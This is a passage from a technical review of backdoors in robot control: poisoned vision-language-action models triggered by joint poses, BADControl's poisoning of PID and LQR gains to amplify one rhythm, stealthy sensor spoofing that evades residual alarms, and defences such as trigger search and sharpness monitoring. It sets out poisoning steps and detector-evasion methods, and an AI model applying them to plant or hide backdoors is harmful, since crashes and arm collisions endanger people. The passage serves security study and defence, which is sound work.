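| OpenVLA | 91.7–94.3% | 90.8–93.3% | 92.1–95.4% |

The attack success rate, shown in the last column, was above 90% in 24 of the 25 combinations. It counts every failed task, including failures that would have happened without the trigger. On the block task, the backdoored ACT model failed in about 21% of trials from the normal pose and 98% from the trigger pose. For π0, the rate rose from about 4% to 96%. The paper gives no failure rate for an unpoisoned model that starts from the trigger pose, so some of the failures may come from the unfamiliar pose rather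 than the backdoor.

Some of the figures are difficult to explain. The reported 100 trials per task can only produce whole percentages, so results such as 98.3% must come from further averaging. In the LIBERO simulator, the attack success rate was between 81.5% and 90.1% on three of the four groups of tasks. In the fourth, which contains long tasks, the trigger made the backdoored ACT model more reliable by the paper's definition of success. The model failed 45.7% of the time from the trigger pose, compared with 51.7% from the normal pose.

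*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) points out that OpenVLA has no direct input for joint angles. If Guo and colleagues obtained their OpenVLA results with the unmodified model, it could have recognised the trigger pose only in the camera images.

For comparison, the team also tested TrojanRobot and BadVLA, two attacks that use visible objects as triggers. They did about as well as State Backdoor in simulation but succeeded in only 36% to 76% of trials on the real arm. This fits the team's explanation that changes in lighting and viewpoint make visual triggers unreliable, while joint angles stay the same from one room to another. Researchers are still developing visual triggers. *FlowHijack* (2026), which includes trials on a real Franka arm, describes a backdoor that can respond to the state of an ordinary object in the scene.

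Training the poisoned model further may weaken the backdoor. Guo and colleagues found this when they used their method as a watermark that would let a dataset's owner check whether somebody had trained a model on the data. The watermark survived a little extra training but became harder to detect as training continued.

### A reproduction with false joint angles

Syeda and Elmahallawy reproduced State Backdoor with SmolVLA, using recordings from a similar arm, the SO-100. They altered 20% of the recordings, twice the share in the original study. The attack succeeded in 86% of tests on a cube-sorting task and 74% of those on a pick-and-place task.

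Their trigger differs from a technician's because they gave the model the trigger pose's joint angles at every time step, regardless of the joints' actual positions. With true readings, the trigger pose would disappear from the joint angles as soon as the arm moved. The reproduction therefore resembles sensors stuck at false values more than an arm in an unusual starting pose. Guo and colleagues' equations leave it unclear which version they used, since the model receives the starting pose in one equation and the current joint angles in another.

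The reproduction is closer to sensor spoofing than the original was, but its false angles existed only in software. To produce the same input from outside, an attacker would have to freeze the readings of six joints at once. If the motors also used those readings to control the joints, the arm could not move normally.

Syeda and Elmahallawy's success rates are also not comparable with those of Guo and colleagues. They tested the model on 100 recorded moments from each dataset, without moving an arm, and counted a success when the first action it predicted was close to the intended failed action. They also filmed a demonstration of their attacks on a physical arm, but the demonstration was scripted and did not use a poisoned model.

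They also ran four detectors on the reproduced backdoor, and three of them caught it on both tasks:

- An Isolation Forest, which learns what normal actions look like and flags unusual ones, flagged 98% of the triggered actions in cube sorting and 96% in pick-and-place.
- A comparison of the model's actions with and without the trigger gave difference scores of 110 and 61, far above the alarm threshold of 1.
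- A repetition test presents the same triggered input twice and raises an alarm if the failed action appears the second time in more than 30% of cases. It appeared in 80% and 79%.

The fourth detector, STRIP, missed the backdoor. STRIP mixes random material into the input and checks whether the outputs vary unusually little, which may mean that a trigger is controlling them.

The repetition test and the comparison of actions both require examples that contain the trigger, which someone checking an unfamiliar model would not have. The Isolation Forest needs only examples of normal actions, so it could run while the robot works. However, the team set it to flag about 10% of normal actions, which would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds on a robot that makes one decision per second.

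## Controllers poisoned to overreact to one rhythm

A neural network contains thousands of adjustable numbers, and training can hide a rule in them, such as reversing at a force of 7.3 newtons. Many robots and cars also use simpler controllers with only three or four adjustable numbers, called gains. In *BADControl*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in these controllers too. The trigger is an oscillation at one chosen frequency. The poisoned controller amplifies this oscillation until the vehicle crashes or leaves its lane.

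### Calculating gains from a recording

The team attacked two standard designs. A PID controller works from the error e, the difference between a measured value and its target:

command = Kp × e + Ki × (accumulated error) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies each of several measurements by its own gain and adds the results. In a cruise controller, the measurements include the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. The engineer chooses the gains that minimise a combination of squared errors and squared commands.

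Engineers can calculate the gains directly from recorded commands and measurements. In virtual reference feedback tuning, the method used for the PID controllers, they specify how the finished system should respond to a new target. For each moment in the recording, software works out which target would have produced the measured value if the system had already behaved that way. This gives the error the controller would have received, and the recorded command is the output it should have produced in response. The software then finds the gains that best fit these pairs of errors and commands.

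Suppose a controller has only the gain Kp, and three records pair errors of 1, 2 and 3 with commands of 0.5, 1.1 and 1.4. The least-squares fit is

Kp = (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.1 + 3 × 1.4) ÷ (1² + 2² + 3²) ≈ 0.493

Raising the last command by 0.1 increases Kp by 0.021, three times as much as the same change to the first command. An attacker who wants to alter few records would start with the last one.

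### How a ripple grows

To measure a frequency response, an engineer feeds a small, steady oscillation at one frequency into the closed loop (the controller and the machine together), waits for the motion to settle, and divides the size of the resulting oscillation by the size of the input. This ratio is the loop's gain at that frequency, which is different from the controller's own gains. The H-infinity norm is the largest loop gain across all frequencies.

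Suppose a car's lane sensor has a ripple that pushes the car 5 centimetres off course once per cycle, always in time with the car's own tendency to weave. If a share r of each swing remains one cycle later, the swing grows towards

5 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − r)

With r = 0 the gain is 1, and with r = 0.95 it is 20.

| Cycles of the same ripple | Swing with a gain of 1 | Swing with a gain of 20 |
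|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 5 | 5 cm | 23 cm |
| 20 | 5 cm | 64 cm |
| Final size | 5 cm | 100 cm |

In Burbano's simulations, a car touches the lane marking when it is 75.5 centimetres off centre. The car with a gain of 20 would reach that distance in the 28th cycle. If successive pushes went in opposite directions, they would mostly cancel and the swing would settle at 2.6 centimetres.

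The weaving after a single bump also dies away, so ordinary driving can look normal. With r = 0.95, a careful tester might notice the weaving because it takes about 14 cycles to halve, but a smaller peak is easier to hide.

### Raising the peak

The attacker needs access to the recording, for example through a test car's data logger or an outside data supplier. The attacker also has to know how the engineer will calculate the gains, and needs a model of the vehicle. Burbano and colleagues then proceed as follows:

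1. They calculate how strongly each recorded number affects the loop's largest gain, and select the most influential ones.
2. They change the selected numbers in the direction that raises this gain, up to a fixed limit.
3. They recalculate the controller and check that the loop is still stable, meaning that disturbances eventually die away.
4. They repeat the process until they reach a set number of rounds or the loop becomes unstable, in which case they keep the last stable version.

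The method relies on small changes and the stability check to keep the car's ordinary behaviour close to that under a clean controller, because none of these steps directly requires the car to drive normally.

In a lane-keeping test with an LQR controller, the researchers altered 10% of the recorded numbers by at most 0.1% of the largest value in the dataset. If that value were 2 metres, no position would change by more than 2 millimetres. The loop's largest gain rose from 1 to 2.5. With a limit of 0.04% for the same share of the numbers, the gain rose only to 1.1, but altering all the numbers within that limit raised it to 3.5. The paper's figures are inconsistent, since elsewhere it lists 2.5 for the PID controller and 1.9 for the LQR.

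Across the four main simulated controllers, the largest gains were between 1.5 and 5.2, far below the invented 20.

Earlier work by one of the team helps explain why such small changes matter. In *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control*, Sasahara (2025) simulated three connected tanks. With clean data, the LQR controller removed almost all the error in one step. Changing the data by at most 0.5% produced a controller under which the error slowly grew. The attack was easier because the recordings were very short and the attacker knew them exactly. An attacker who had to guess the data typically needed changes 10 to 100 times larger.

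### A car that speeds up and slows down

Burbano and colleagues tested cruise control in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacker drives in front of a car with an unpoisoned cruise controller, and the victim follows that car. When the attacker alternately brakes and accelerates, the middle car does the same, which passes the rhythm to the victim. The victim then hits the middle car, and the attacker drives away undamaged.

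| Attacker's maximum acceleration | Clean controllers | Poisoned PID | Poisoned LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 3 m/s² | 0% crashed | 33% crashed | 78% crashed |
| 3.5 to 5 m/s² | 0% crashed | 100% crashed | 100% crashed |

In one crash at an average of 72 kilometres per hour, the attacker's rhythm repeated about every 11 seconds and its acceleration peaked at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the acceleration followed a smooth wave, the attacker's speed rose and fell by about 16 kilometres per hour around the average. With a peak of 5 metres per second squared, the speed would rise and fall by about 33 kilometres per hour. Other drivers would notice this, although they might blame bad driving.

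The crash happened soon after the first full cycle, so a gain that builds up over many cycles cannot fully explain it. Timing also mattered, because the victim was still braking when the traffic ahead accelerated, then sped up to 100 kilometres per hour while the traffic slowed.

For lane keeping, the proposed trigger is a row of patches on the road that makes the measured lane position swing from side to side. The team chose a swing just large enough for a car with a clean controller to touch the lane marking. The same swing put 62% of the car's width over the line with the poisoned PID controller and 43% with the poisoned LQR. The car was then about 2.05 and 1.65 metres off centre, respectively. These distances are 2.7 and 2.2 times the clean car's deviation, which roughly matches the reported gains of 2.5 and 1.9. The paper gives little detail on the patches or how a camera responded to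 them, so it is better evidence about the controller than about the patches.

The team also tested two small robotic vehicles, one following the other at 1 metre per second and measuring the distance by LiDAR, which reported true distances throughout. The poisoned follower crashed in half the trials when the leader varied its speed by up to 0.25 metres per second, and in all of them at 0.5 and 0.75. A clean follower never crashed. Each attack setting had only three runs, but they show that the backdoor works with real sensors and motors.

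To test whether the backdoor would escape notice, the team ran Acero, a program that searches for dangerous manoeuvres by other cars. In 30 runs per controller, it found one crash with the PID and none with the LQR. Acero is a poor test for this kind of backdoor because it picks the action that brings a collision closest at each step, while this attack has to let the gap grow before it shrinks. An engineer with a model of the car could calculate the frequency response and look for an unexpected peak, which is much easier with four gains than with a neural network.

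### Poisoning without a trigger

Earlier attacks on recorded data produced controllers that performed badly all the time. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, attacked virtual reference feedback tuning in simulation. Up to 89% of the resulting loops were unstable when they altered both commands and measurements, but almost none were when they altered only the measurements. They also steered the gains close to chosen values, but the loop's frequency response did not match the intended peak. They suggested defining the attacker's goal in terms of frequency, which Burbano's group later did.

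King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, showed that false state measurements alone can lead a learner to gains the attacker has chosen. They call this sensor spoofing, but the attacker edits stored data before the learner uses them. The learner fits a model to the data:

rate of change of state = A × state + B × command

It then calculates the best gains for that model. The attacker works backwards from the chosen gains, looking for a false A, as close as possible to the true one, for which those gains would be best, and then generates false measurements from the false model.

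In a simulated car suspension, the attacker chose gains suited to a spring one eighth as stiff as the real one. The learner's gain for the position of the car body was −1.7, close to the target of −1.74, compared with −0.31 from clean data. The suspension took slightly longer to settle, which would make the ride less comfortable. This attack gives finer control over the gains than BADControl does, but the attacker cannot choose when the fault appears. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) describes a similar attack, which steers a learner to a chosen policy by corrupting its data with a deceptive input.

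An attacker who only wants the controller to fail needs less knowledge. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) proved that false state data can make every controller designed from them unstable, even if the attacker has no model of the system and doesn't know the design method. For a single quantity, a stable loop multiplies the error at each step by a number between −1 and 1. The false data make this multiplier look at least 2 larger than it is. If the difference is exactly 2 and the engineer designs for 0.5, the actual multiplier is −1.5, so the error grows by half and changes sign at every step. The first proper test would expose this fault, whereas BADControl's stability check avoids such an obvious failure.

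Checking the recording for anomalies may not reveal the poisoning. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the data that do not alter a residual-based anomaly score.

### Two defences and what they cost

Regularisation adds a penalty to the calculation of the gains, so that the result depends less on small details in the data. For a PID controller, the penalty is

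λ × (Kp² + Ki² + Kd²)

A larger λ makes the gains smaller. If λ is too large, they approach zero and the controller hardly reacts to anything. Burbano and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 and reported the best result for each controller.

| Poisoned controller | Largest gain without regularisation | Largest gain with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
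| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Regularisation did not help the most strongly poisoned controller. The LQR method penalises an intermediate quantity rather than the gains, so the calculation can still produce a sharp peak.

The paper does not report how well the regularised controllers drove. In Sasahara's simulations of LQR controllers for six systems, including a motor and an aircraft's pitch control, regularisation reduced the success rate of attacks from 100% to between 0% and 30%, with almost no loss of performance. But those attacks were meant to make the loop unstable, and the cruise-control result shows that a stable loop can still overreact to one rhythm.

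In robust optimisation, the engineer assumes that no recorded number is wrong by more than a limit ε, and looks for the best controller that is guaranteed to keep the largest gain below a set value for every dataset within that limit. There are infinitely many such datasets, but a result from Kaminaga and Sasahara's *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation* (2025) reduces the requirement to one condition that a computer can check. In Burbano's cruise-control test, the protected LQR controller had nearly the same frequency response as a clean one, and the attacker could not cause a crash.

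This protection can worsen performance in other respects. Sasahara tested a version that guarantees stability and compared its LQR cost with an ideal controller's, on a scale where 1 means no loss.

| Largest error allowed for, as a share of the largest recorded value | Cost relative to the ideal | Systems with no solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1.00–1.20 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.001% | 1.00–3.21 | 0 of 6 |
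| 0.01% | 1.01–5.62 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.1% | 2.86 | 5 of 6 |
| 1% | – | 6 of 6 |

The lane-keeping attack used changes of up to 0.1%. At that level, the method found a controller for only one of Sasahara's six systems, so engineers who want this guarantee may need to protect the data well enough to justify assuming a smaller limit.

### Is a rhythm easier to deliver than a value?

In theory, a rhythm should be easier to inject through a spoofed sensor than an exact value. A linear system can change the size and timing of a steady oscillation, but not its frequency. A filter that halves every signal turns a trigger value of 7.3 into 3.65, but it leaves a rhythm intact, and the attacker can make up for the loss with a stronger signal. The robot's real motion adds to the false oscillation without removing it, so the attacker does not have to cancel that motion, as they would to hold a reading at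 an exact value.

The cruise-control tests support this. The rhythm still caused crashes after passing through another car, and random errors of up to 0.6 metres per second squared in the attacker's acceleration did not reduce the number of crashes. With errors of up to 1 metre per second squared, there were still 60% as many crashes as with no errors.

However, no one in these studies delivered the rhythm by spoofing a sensor, and Burbano and colleagues leave sensor manipulation to future work. Acoustic injection produces oscillating readings, but the rhythm in the cruise-control crash was only about 0.09 cycles per second. A tiny drift in the sensor's clock can shift the false wave's frequency by more than that, so the attacker would have to correct it continually. With road patches, the rhythm depends on the victim's speed. If the patches are 40 metres apart, a car passes one every 2 seconds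 at 20 metres per second but every 1.6 seconds at 25, which may miss a narrow peak in the controller's response. Real motors and brakes also have limits, beyond which the response is no longer linear and the amplification usually falls.

A trigger rhythm can also occur by accident. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven car models on the road and found that all their cruise controllers could amplify speed changes from the car ahead. In a line of identical cars with no backdoor, a disturbance of 6 miles per hour grew to 25. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), a study of a 2015 electric car, found that a system that amplifies some disturbances can still damp others. Ordinary stop-and-go traffic might therefore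 set off a poisoned cruise controller, and investigators could easily mistake the backdoor for poor tuning.

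## What checks on sensor readings can and cannot catch

A robot's software can test each reading before the controller acts on it, and a buyer can test the controller before installing it. The tests on readings range from checking one number against a fixed limit to comparing every sensor's readings with a model of the robot. Stronger tests catch more false readings but rely on more assumptions about the robot and the attacker.

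### Limits on a reading and on how fast it changes

A range check rejects readings outside set limits. A rate check rejects readings that change faster than the robot could move. The table applies both checks to triggers from Ma and colleagues' simulations, assuming the standard versions of the simulators. It also includes a test that compares related numbers in the same observation.

| Trigger | Can the value occur? | What would catch it |
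|---|---|---|
| Hopper, sine of an angle = 5 | No | Range check |
| CartPole, cart speed = 100 | Not in normal operation | Range check, with limits taken from normal operation |
| Lander, angle = 3.14 | Yes, upside down | Rate check |
| MountainCar, position = −0.07 | Yes | Rate check, unless the car is already close to −0.07 |
| Acrobot, cosine of an angle = −1 | Yes | Comparison with the sine |
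| Lander, left leg contact = 0 | Yes, throughout normal flight | Nothing during flight |

In MountainCar, a small car has to rock its way out of a valley. It starts at a position between −0.6 and −0.4 and moves at most 0.07 per step, so a jump from −0.5 to −0.07 is about six times the largest possible move. Acrobot is a two-link swinging arm whose observation contains the sine and cosine of each angle, and the squares of the two must add up to 1. If the true sine is 0.8 and the true cosine is 0.6, and the attacker changes the cosine to −1, the squares add up to 1.64.

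A check that rejects only values beyond the simulator's limits would miss the many triggers that lie exactly on a limit. The simulator also defines no limit for the cart's speed.

A good range check is useful even against attackers who know about it. It forces them to use more ordinary sensor readings as triggers, which makes the backdoor more likely to go off by accident.

A check can stop a trigger only if it runs before the policy receives the reading, because a backdoored policy responds in the same time step. The software also needs a substitute for any reading it rejects. Schiaparelli's software detected that its radar and inertial data disagreed, but used the radar data anyway.

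### Adding up small residuals

A stronger test uses the residual r, the gap between a reading and its predicted value. The simplest version raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. A cumulative test, often called CUSUM, also catches smaller errors that persist:

S = max(0, S + |r| − b)

S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold. The engineer sets b somewhat above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so S usually stays near zero.

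Suppose a gyroscope's readings are in degrees per second, b is 1 and the threshold is 5. One reading that is wrong by 8 raises S to 7, which sets off the alarm at once. A constant residual of 1.5 adds 0.5 to S at every step and sets off the alarm at the 11th. But a constant residual of 0.9 never raises S above zero. If no other sensor corrected the error, the calculated angle would be wrong by 54 degrees after a minute. Lowering b would catch this error, but ordinary noise would then cause more false alarms.

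Residuals also shrink as the state estimator adapts to a false reading. The next table leaves out noise and uses the same b and threshold for a joint angle in degrees. The filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new reading. In one attack, the sensor suddenly reads 5 degrees too high. In the other, the error grows by 0.1 degrees per step until it reaches 5.

| Step | Sudden error | Residual | S | Gradual error | Residual | S |
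|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.0 | 7.0 (alarm) | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.7 | 12.3 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0 |

By step 50, the sensor is off by 5 degrees and S is zero in both cases. The sudden error causes an alarm only while the filter is adjusting to it, and the gradual error never causes one. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes the same weakness in drones, where residual tests respond well to abrupt offsets but raise no alarm for a long time under slow drift.

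### Steering a robot arm without an alarm

Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2026), in *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence*, simulated how far an attacker could exploit this weakness on a six-joint arm about 3 metres long. The arm's alarm used a chi-squared test, which squares the residuals and scales them by their normal spread. For one joint with a typical residual of σ, this gives

z = r² ÷ σ²

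With six joints, z averages 6 in normal operation, so the total over 100 samples averages 600. The alarm sounded when the total exceeded 779. At that threshold, noise alone sets off the alarm for about one sample in a million. The arm took a sample every 3 milliseconds, so there would be about one false alarm every 50 minutes, although the paper gives one every 0.95 years.

The simulated attacker knew everything about the arm and its defences and could alter every joint reading at every step. Before each change, the attacker calculated how the arm would respond, then chose the change that best moved the hand along a planned path without exceeding a limit on z. The arm was supposed to hold its hand still, but the attacker moved the hand as much as 3.68 metres away without setting off the alarm, and kept it within 0.28 metres of the planned path.

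The paper's defence adds a second prediction of the arm's position, calculated from the motor commands alone, so false readings cannot directly corrupt it. The software compares this prediction with the ordinary estimate and weakens the commands as the difference between them grows. With the paper's settings, the commands keep 99.9% of their strength at a disagreement score of 50, 80% at 100 and less than 1% at 150.

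The defence reduced the largest deviation from 3.68 to 1.5 metres, and the typical deviation from 2.2 to 0.82 metres. A hand 1.5 metres out of place could still hit someone. The commands set accelerations, so weakening them does not by itself stop an arm that is already moving. The stability proof also assumes a constant weakening factor, but in use the factor changes all the time.

A prediction from commands alone gradually drifts, so the software must periodically reset it to the sensor-based estimate. In the simulation, the attack began just after a reset. If a reset happens during an attack, the prediction restarts from the false position, which a patient attacker might exploit. However, no physical attack described so far gives an attacker such exact control over six joint sensors at once.

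### How many false sensors can a robot tolerate?

Extra sensors can show that a reading is false and sometimes replace it. *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2014) proves that software can recover the true state despite q false sensors only if it could still work out the state after losing any 2q of the system's sensors.

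Suppose two different states could both explain the readings, with a different group of q sensors being false in each case. Both states must then match the readings from all the sensors outside the two groups. If those remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. When half the sensors or more are false, the two groups can cover every sensor, leaving none to determine the state, so no method can always recover it.

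A trolley on a straight track might have three position sensors. Each one alone can determine the trolley's position and, from successive readings, its speed. If two sensors report 5 metres and the third reports 8, the software can reject the third, so the trolley tolerates one false sensor.

If a speed sensor replaces one of the position sensors, three sensors are no longer enough to correct an error, because the speed sensor alone cannot determine the position. For example, suppose the two position sensors report 5 and 8 metres, both readings rise by 1 metre per second, and the speed sensor also reports 1 metre per second. The software can tell that a position sensor is wrong, but not which one. It can still detect one false sensor because detecting q false sensors requires only that the position can be determined after any q sensors are removed.

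The theorem applies to linear systems without noise. It also assumes that the software has an exact model and knows the true commands, and that the attacker targets the same sensors throughout. A walking robot fits these conditions poorly, because its equations change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. Noise can hide a small false offset. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* notes that detection algorithms in general often assume that the system's picture of the world is accurate or has a limited error.

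The number of sensors can also be misleading, because one signal may affect several of them. Gao and colleagues found that both IMUs on a drone were vulnerable to sound. If an attacker shifts the satellite-derived position of every drone in a swarm by 10 metres in the same direction, the distances between the drones stay the same, so comparing those distances does not reveal the attack. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) proposes using some drones as fixed references. In its simulations, when all the reference drones drifted in the direction of the attack, a simple comparison detected only 12% of attacks. A correction based on an attack-free period raised this to 97%.

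### When commands and reports change together

An attacker who controls both the commands sent to a robot and the position it reports can leave no residual. Troha (2026), in *Georgia Tech Researchers Expose Hidden Cybersecurity Risk in Mobile Robots*, describes work by Jun Ueda and Hyukbin Kwon on such attacks. Suppose a remote controller orders a robot to drive 1 metre forwards. The attacker reverses the order, so the robot drives 1 metre backwards, and then reverses the position report, so the controller receives the report it expected. The attacker could also double every commanded speed and halve every reported distance.

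The attack works because a mirrored or scaled movement obeys the same equations as the original. According to Ueda, the attacker needs to know the structure of those equations, but not the robot's inertia, wheel size or controller settings. When Ueda and Kwon tested the attacks on a TurtleBot 3, the robot followed a completely different path from the one its controller recorded, and conventional detection methods failed to detect the attacks.

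One countermeasure is for the robot to send an additional number, calculated from its state, that simple scaling or mirroring does not preserve. As an invented example, the robot could send x + x², where x is its position. If the robot is at −1 and the attacker changes the report to +1, the extra number should be 2, but the robot sends 0, and reversing the sign of 0 still gives 0. An attacker who watches for long enough might work out the formula, so the operator has to change it often.

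The attack requires access to the data links in both directions. An attacker who only uses sound, light or a magnet near one sensor does not have that access. Independent observation, such as from a room camera on a separate link, would show that the robot was in the wrong place.

### Which attacks have defences stopped?

Ma and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues' LiDAR attack to support the idea that attackers could deliver their triggers. They also cite *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2023), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, drones and automated guided vehicles. Xu and colleagues traced 44 routes by which sensor data can affect a vehicle's actions and derived 103 possible attacks from them. Earlier researchers had carried out 26 of these, and nobody had tried the other 77.

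The review leaves out defences, so it cannot show which of the 103 attacks would get past one. It also excludes backdoors and controllers that use a single learned model to turn sensor data directly into commands. Its support for the individual triggers is uneven:

- The lander's trigger uses a force sensor, which is not among the six types of sensor in the review.
- The walker's trigger uses an IMU. The review covers real acoustic attacks on IMUs, but not on walking robots.
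- The half-cheetah's trigger is a false speed from a LiDAR. The review lists this attack as untried. Xu and colleagues expected it to be easy to demonstrate, because earlier attacks had already made LiDAR software lose track of objects.

One new attack used a simulated drone near a car to make a LiDAR detector misplace the car. Another altered camera scenes until positioning software mistook one street for another. Both tests used recorded driving data and software, without a physical vehicle.

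Two earlier attacks in the review targeted a common safeguard, the use of several sensors together. One falsified satellite positions to push a self-driving car off the road or into oncoming traffic, even though the car's positioning software also used other sensors. The other used a specially shaped 3D-printed obstacle to deceive a camera and a LiDAR at the same time, so comparing their readings gave no warning.

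More recent studies have tested whether a drone can keep flying when its sensor readings are false. *ARMOR* (2025) compares a new learned controller with two others, HRP and RARL. RARL trains a policy against an adversary, much as Shi and colleagues did with their walking robot. Each cell in the table gives the share of successful flights, then the share of crashes.

| Sensor under attack | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
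|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 40%, 50% | 82%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| Gyroscope | 32%, 60% | 78%, 0% | 83%, 0% |
| Accelerometer | 30%, 50% | 80%, 0% | 83%, 0% |
| Magnetometer | 62%, 15% | 92%, 0% | 94%, 0% |

RARL already prevented all the crashes, and ARMOR's success rate was only 2 to 5 percentage points higher. ARMOR also did better than the other two when the false GPS offset grew slowly, as it does in attacks that residual tests tend to miss. When the gyroscope readings were false, about one flight in six still failed.

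Another approach is to replace the false sensor readings with predicted ones. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a drone that detects a false GPS altitude when the reading does not fit the drone's recent commands. The software then uses altitudes predicted from a physical model to return the drone to a safe height. Recovery improved with data from sensors the attacker had not affected. The paper names resistance to adversarial inputs as a remaining challenge, since an attacker could also target the learned recovery controller.

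These studies do not test a backdoored policy. A controller that tolerates a false GPS offset might still contain a hidden response to one particular reading.

### Searching a policy for triggers

A buyer can look for a backdoor by trying many inputs. *PolicyCleanse*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, presents a way to search for backdoors in games where two simulated robots compete. The trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent that makes the victim fall over or otherwise lose.

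The search trains a new opponent and rewards it whenever the suspect policy does badly. The opponent makes a limited number of moves, then stands still for 50 steps while the software adds up the suspect policy's rewards. The wait is necessary because the damage may take dozens of steps to show. If the suspect falls, or its total is unusually low, the software treats the opponent's moves as a possible trigger. It repeats the search from different starting conditions because a trigger may work only in some of them.

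To use the method, the buyer needs a working simulator and its rewards, but not the network's parameters or training records. Guo, Li and colleagues report that the method distinguished every backdoored policy from the clean ones in the games they tested.

They did not test it on sensor triggers. The search could be much simpler for a trigger in a single reading. The lander has eight readings, so trying 1,000 values for each takes 8,000 tests, which the buyer would repeat in several situations. If the trigger needs particular values in two readings, there are 28 pairs of readings and a million combinations for each pair, or 28 million tests. If the trigger is a rhythm, as in the poisoned cruise controllers, the buyer would have to try whole sequences.

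The search also relies on a triggered policy soon earning less reward, so it could miss a backdoor that does little harm in the simulator or acts only after a long delay. It could also raise a false alarm, because a clean policy may fail when it receives a speed of 100, which it never received in training. The buyer has to trust the simulator as well. The Daze simulator discarded the attacker's target action during training, and a malicious simulator could hide the damage in the same way during a test.

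### Removing a backdoor

Once the search has found a possible trigger, the buyer can retrain the policy to respond properly. Guo, Li and colleagues collect the runs in which the trigger worked, replace the harmful actions with ones that earn more reward, and train on these runs together with normal ones. The cleaned policies won at least 3% more often than policies cleaned by an earlier method, which only continued ordinary training. That method's developers had reported that it did not remove all the hidden behaviour.

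This kind of cleaning depends on finding the right trigger. If the search finds a different input that also makes the robot fall, retraining on that input may leave the original backdoor in place.

Developers could instead try to make backdoors harder to plant. Ma and colleagues observed in *Angel or Demon* that a backdoor tends to create a few unusually large weights in the network. They tested weight clipping, which caps the size of every weight during training. The table shows the average results when the attacker added the backdoor to a finished policy and kept the cap.

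| Tasks | Attack success, no cap | Attack success, cap | Task performance, no cap | Task performance, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classic control tasks | 0.736 | 0.604 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker | 0.234 | 0.276 | 1.000 | 0.873 |
| Three robots | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.745 | 0.544 |

The cap roughly halved the attack's success on the robots but slightly raised it on the lander and walker. The paper still describes clipping as a consistent protection. Task performance fell in all three groups, which might help a buyer notice that something was wrong. But the paper acknowledges that an attacker can remove the cap with little effect on the policy's performance. It does not test whether clipping the weights of an already backdoored policy would remove the backdoor.

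### Sharpness as a warning sign

A backdoor may also leave signs during training. Sharpness measures how strongly a network's training error responds to small changes in its weights. Near the best value of a single weight, the error grows roughly as

½ × h × (change in weight)²

where h is the sharpness. A change of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the error if h is 2, but adds 10 if h is 2,000. For a whole network, Ma and colleagues used the value of h in the steepest direction.

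The rare trigger records, with their large rewards, can make the error surface much steeper, or sharper. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, backdoor attacks increased the spread between the highest and lowest sharpness during training by 635%, while the spread in the size of the weights grew by 99%. Ma and colleagues suggest that a developer could watch for sudden jumps or drops in sharpness, but they did not build a detector.

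A single alarm threshold would not work for every task, because sharpness ranged from about −1.7 to 2.7 in one robot task and from about −25,800 to 36,400 in another. Researchers also know little about what besides a backdoor can make sharpness abnormal. An attacker can hide abnormal sharpness almost completely by using SAM, the training technique that strengthened backdoors on the robots. SAM reduced the sharpness caused by the backdoor to about 2% of its former level.

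Monitoring sharpness throughout training requires access to the training process. It could help a developer whose training data an attacker has altered, but not a buyer who receives only the finished policy.

### Why one kind of check cannot replace the other

A sensor-triggered backdoor works only if a false reading reaches the policy and the policy contains a harmful response to it. Defenders can use a sensor check to block the reading without knowing anything about the backdoor, or a policy check to find the response without knowing how the attacker would deliver the reading.

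| Attack | Sensor check | Policy check |
|---|---|---|
| False gyroscope reading steers a drone with a clean controller | May detect it, often late | Finds no backdoor |
| False value in one reading triggers a backdoor | Can block it if the value jumps or conflicts with other sensors | Can find it if the search includes that value |
| Foam shape triggers a backdoor | Finds nothing false | Can find it if the search includes similar shapes |
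| Attacker alters commands and position reports together | Finds no mismatch in the reports | Finds no backdoor |

The foam, the printed floor patch and the arm's unusual starting pose all produced true readings, so even a perfect sensor check would not have caught them. The drone attacks exploited the autopilot's slow bias correction, and inspecting the controller for hidden behaviour would have revealed nothing.

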